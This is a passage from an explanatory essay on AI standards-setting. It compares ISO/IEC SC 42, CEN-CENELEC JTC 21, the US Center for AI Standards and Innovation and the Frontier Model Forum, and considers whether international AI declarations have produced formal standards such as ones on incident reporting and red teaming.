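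More of the technical work on that question happens in bodies that don't put their documents to an international vote. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models and writes voluntary guidance. When it was called the AI Safety Institute, it published two drafts of guidance on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing powerful models. American officials can finish such a document without other countries' agreement, but those countries have no duty to use it.

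The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, and that Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes reports on subjects such as risk thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities. Its members know these subjects well and can put a recommendation into practice quickly, but they also approve the recommendations that apply to them.

| Body | Main subject | Who approves the text | What following it brings |
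|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Management, terms, testing methods | National standards bodies worldwide | Certification, for some standards |
| JTC 21 | Requirements for high-risk uses in the EU | European national standards bodies | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites the standard |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Evaluation and security of advanced models | The US government | Consistency with official guidance |
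| Frontier Model Forum | Safety practices at frontier developers | Its member companies | Consistency with other large developers |

A practice can become a de facto standard without a committee's approval. According to Büthe and colleagues' summary, Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman argue that dominant digital platforms can set standards this way because their practices become the rules for others, without any need to consult or bargain. Something similar could happen if customers and regulators came to expect the tests that the Forum's members run. A later SC 42 project might then start from those tests because they were already in general use, in which case the companies would have led the work before the committee first met.

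Three of SC 42's projects could apply to frontier models. According to ETUC, the subcommittee was working in late 2025 on a framework for reporting AI incidents, guidance on the risks of generative AI, and a specification for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But describing how to run a red-team exercise is easier than agreeing on which result should stop a release, so these projects may leave that decision, the most contested one, to governments and developers.

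### Has a declaration produced a standard?

There is no public evidence that any of the declarations since Bletchley has led to a completed formal standard. ISO and IEC published their AI management-system standard in December 2023, a few weeks after Bletchley, but work on it had begun years earlier. The European Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC six months before the summit. The need for EN 18286 came from the EU's AI Act.

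The incident-reporting and red-teaming projects are more plausible candidates. The G7's Hiroshima code covers both subjects, the Call for Control asks governments to share incident reports, and the Paris signatories want common technical standards for evaluation. But both projects began before the Call and the Paris Declaration, and engineers had their own reasons to want them. The clearest evidence would be an original proposal that cited a declaration. JTC 21 and SC 42 keep their unfinished projects confidential, however, so outsiders mostly have to judge from titles and dates.

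The Paris governments could make the link themselves. Experts from five participating members are enough for a new project, and the national standards bodies of Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway could ask SC 42 for a standard on evaluating frontier models. Starting the work would still take two-thirds of the votes cast, and a small number of opponents could block it later. The governments would also have to replace "where appropriate" with a requirement an auditor can check.
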